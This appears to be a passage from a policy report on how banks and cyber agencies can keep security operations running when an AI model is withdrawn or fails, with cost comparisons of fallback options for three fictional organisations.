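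Firms can do some of this without government involvement. APRA and ASIC report that more advanced firms arranged practical workshops after the meetings, and the PRA has commended insurers that planned to act together if a common supplier failed. Firms that share commercially sensitive information may need an exemption from competition law, so they should apply for one before an emergency.

### Notice before a withdrawal

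The US order of June 2026 took effect immediately. With a day's notice, defenders could have finished their scans and saved the results before switching to another model, but anyone misusing the model would also have had an extra day.

In the earlier example of a faulty model, leaving it running for a week had an expected loss of $100 million, or about $14 million a day. If 200 banks rely on the model, giving them a day's notice before withdrawing it is worthwhile only if it saves each bank more than about $71,000. When attackers are already using the model to cause serious damage, each day may cost far more, and withdrawing it immediately is probably right.

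A temporary exemption for vetted defenders would often be better than giving everyone notice, but it would be a mistake if someone had tampered with the model itself.

Only the government that issues the order can grant notice or an exemption. European authorities could ask the United States for a commitment to protect vetted defenders in allied countries, but they could not enforce it. The contract terms techUK favours could require notice when a provider chooses to retire a model, but the provider would still have to obey a government order.

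### Choices for three organisations

The right mix depends on how much work a fallback has to do. These examples of three fictional organisations use the same assumptions as the medium-sized bank example: staff time costs $800 a day, a person takes five minutes to sort an alert, and fixed rules can remove nine out of ten alerts.

| | Small bank | Large bank | National cyber agency |
|---|---|---|---|
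| Alerts per day during an attack | 2,000 | 200,000 | Varies with requests for help |
| Alerts left after applying rules | 200 | 20,000 | Varies |
| Main fallback | Trained staff | Second AI provider on standby | Open-weight model on its own machines |
| If that fails | Public reserve, if there is room | Open-weight model on its own server | Trained analysts |
| Approximate yearly cost | $13,000 | $270,000, plus rehearsals | $5 million, including a reserve of 20 servers |

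With 200 alerts left after the rules are applied, one person at a time could keep up at the small bank, so three people could cover a full day. Two days of practice for each person and ten days a year updating the rules would cost about $13,000. A second provider would cost nearly as much but could fail for some of the same reasons as the main one. Requiring the small bank to buy one could therefore take money from the staff and rules, which are the better option. If the bank buys its security work from an outside company, it should ask that company to demonstrate its fallback.

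At the large bank, about 70 staff would have to be working at any moment to sort the cases the rules left, so another model is the practical choice. A second provider would cover most ordinary outages. If three days without payments would cost the bank $200 million, a server would save it an average of $800,000 a year, more than three times the server's extra cost. The bank should tell its regulator which backup provider it has chosen and how much capacity it would need.

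The cyber agency should assume that a foreign government could cut off its access to commercial models, so its main fallback must run on its own machines. Because other organisations would turn to it for help, it should also maintain the list of responders who qualify for priority and give AI providers an up-to-date copy. If it runs the public reserve, it must decide in advance who gets the 20 places, since 100 banks and many hospitals might ask for one on the same night.
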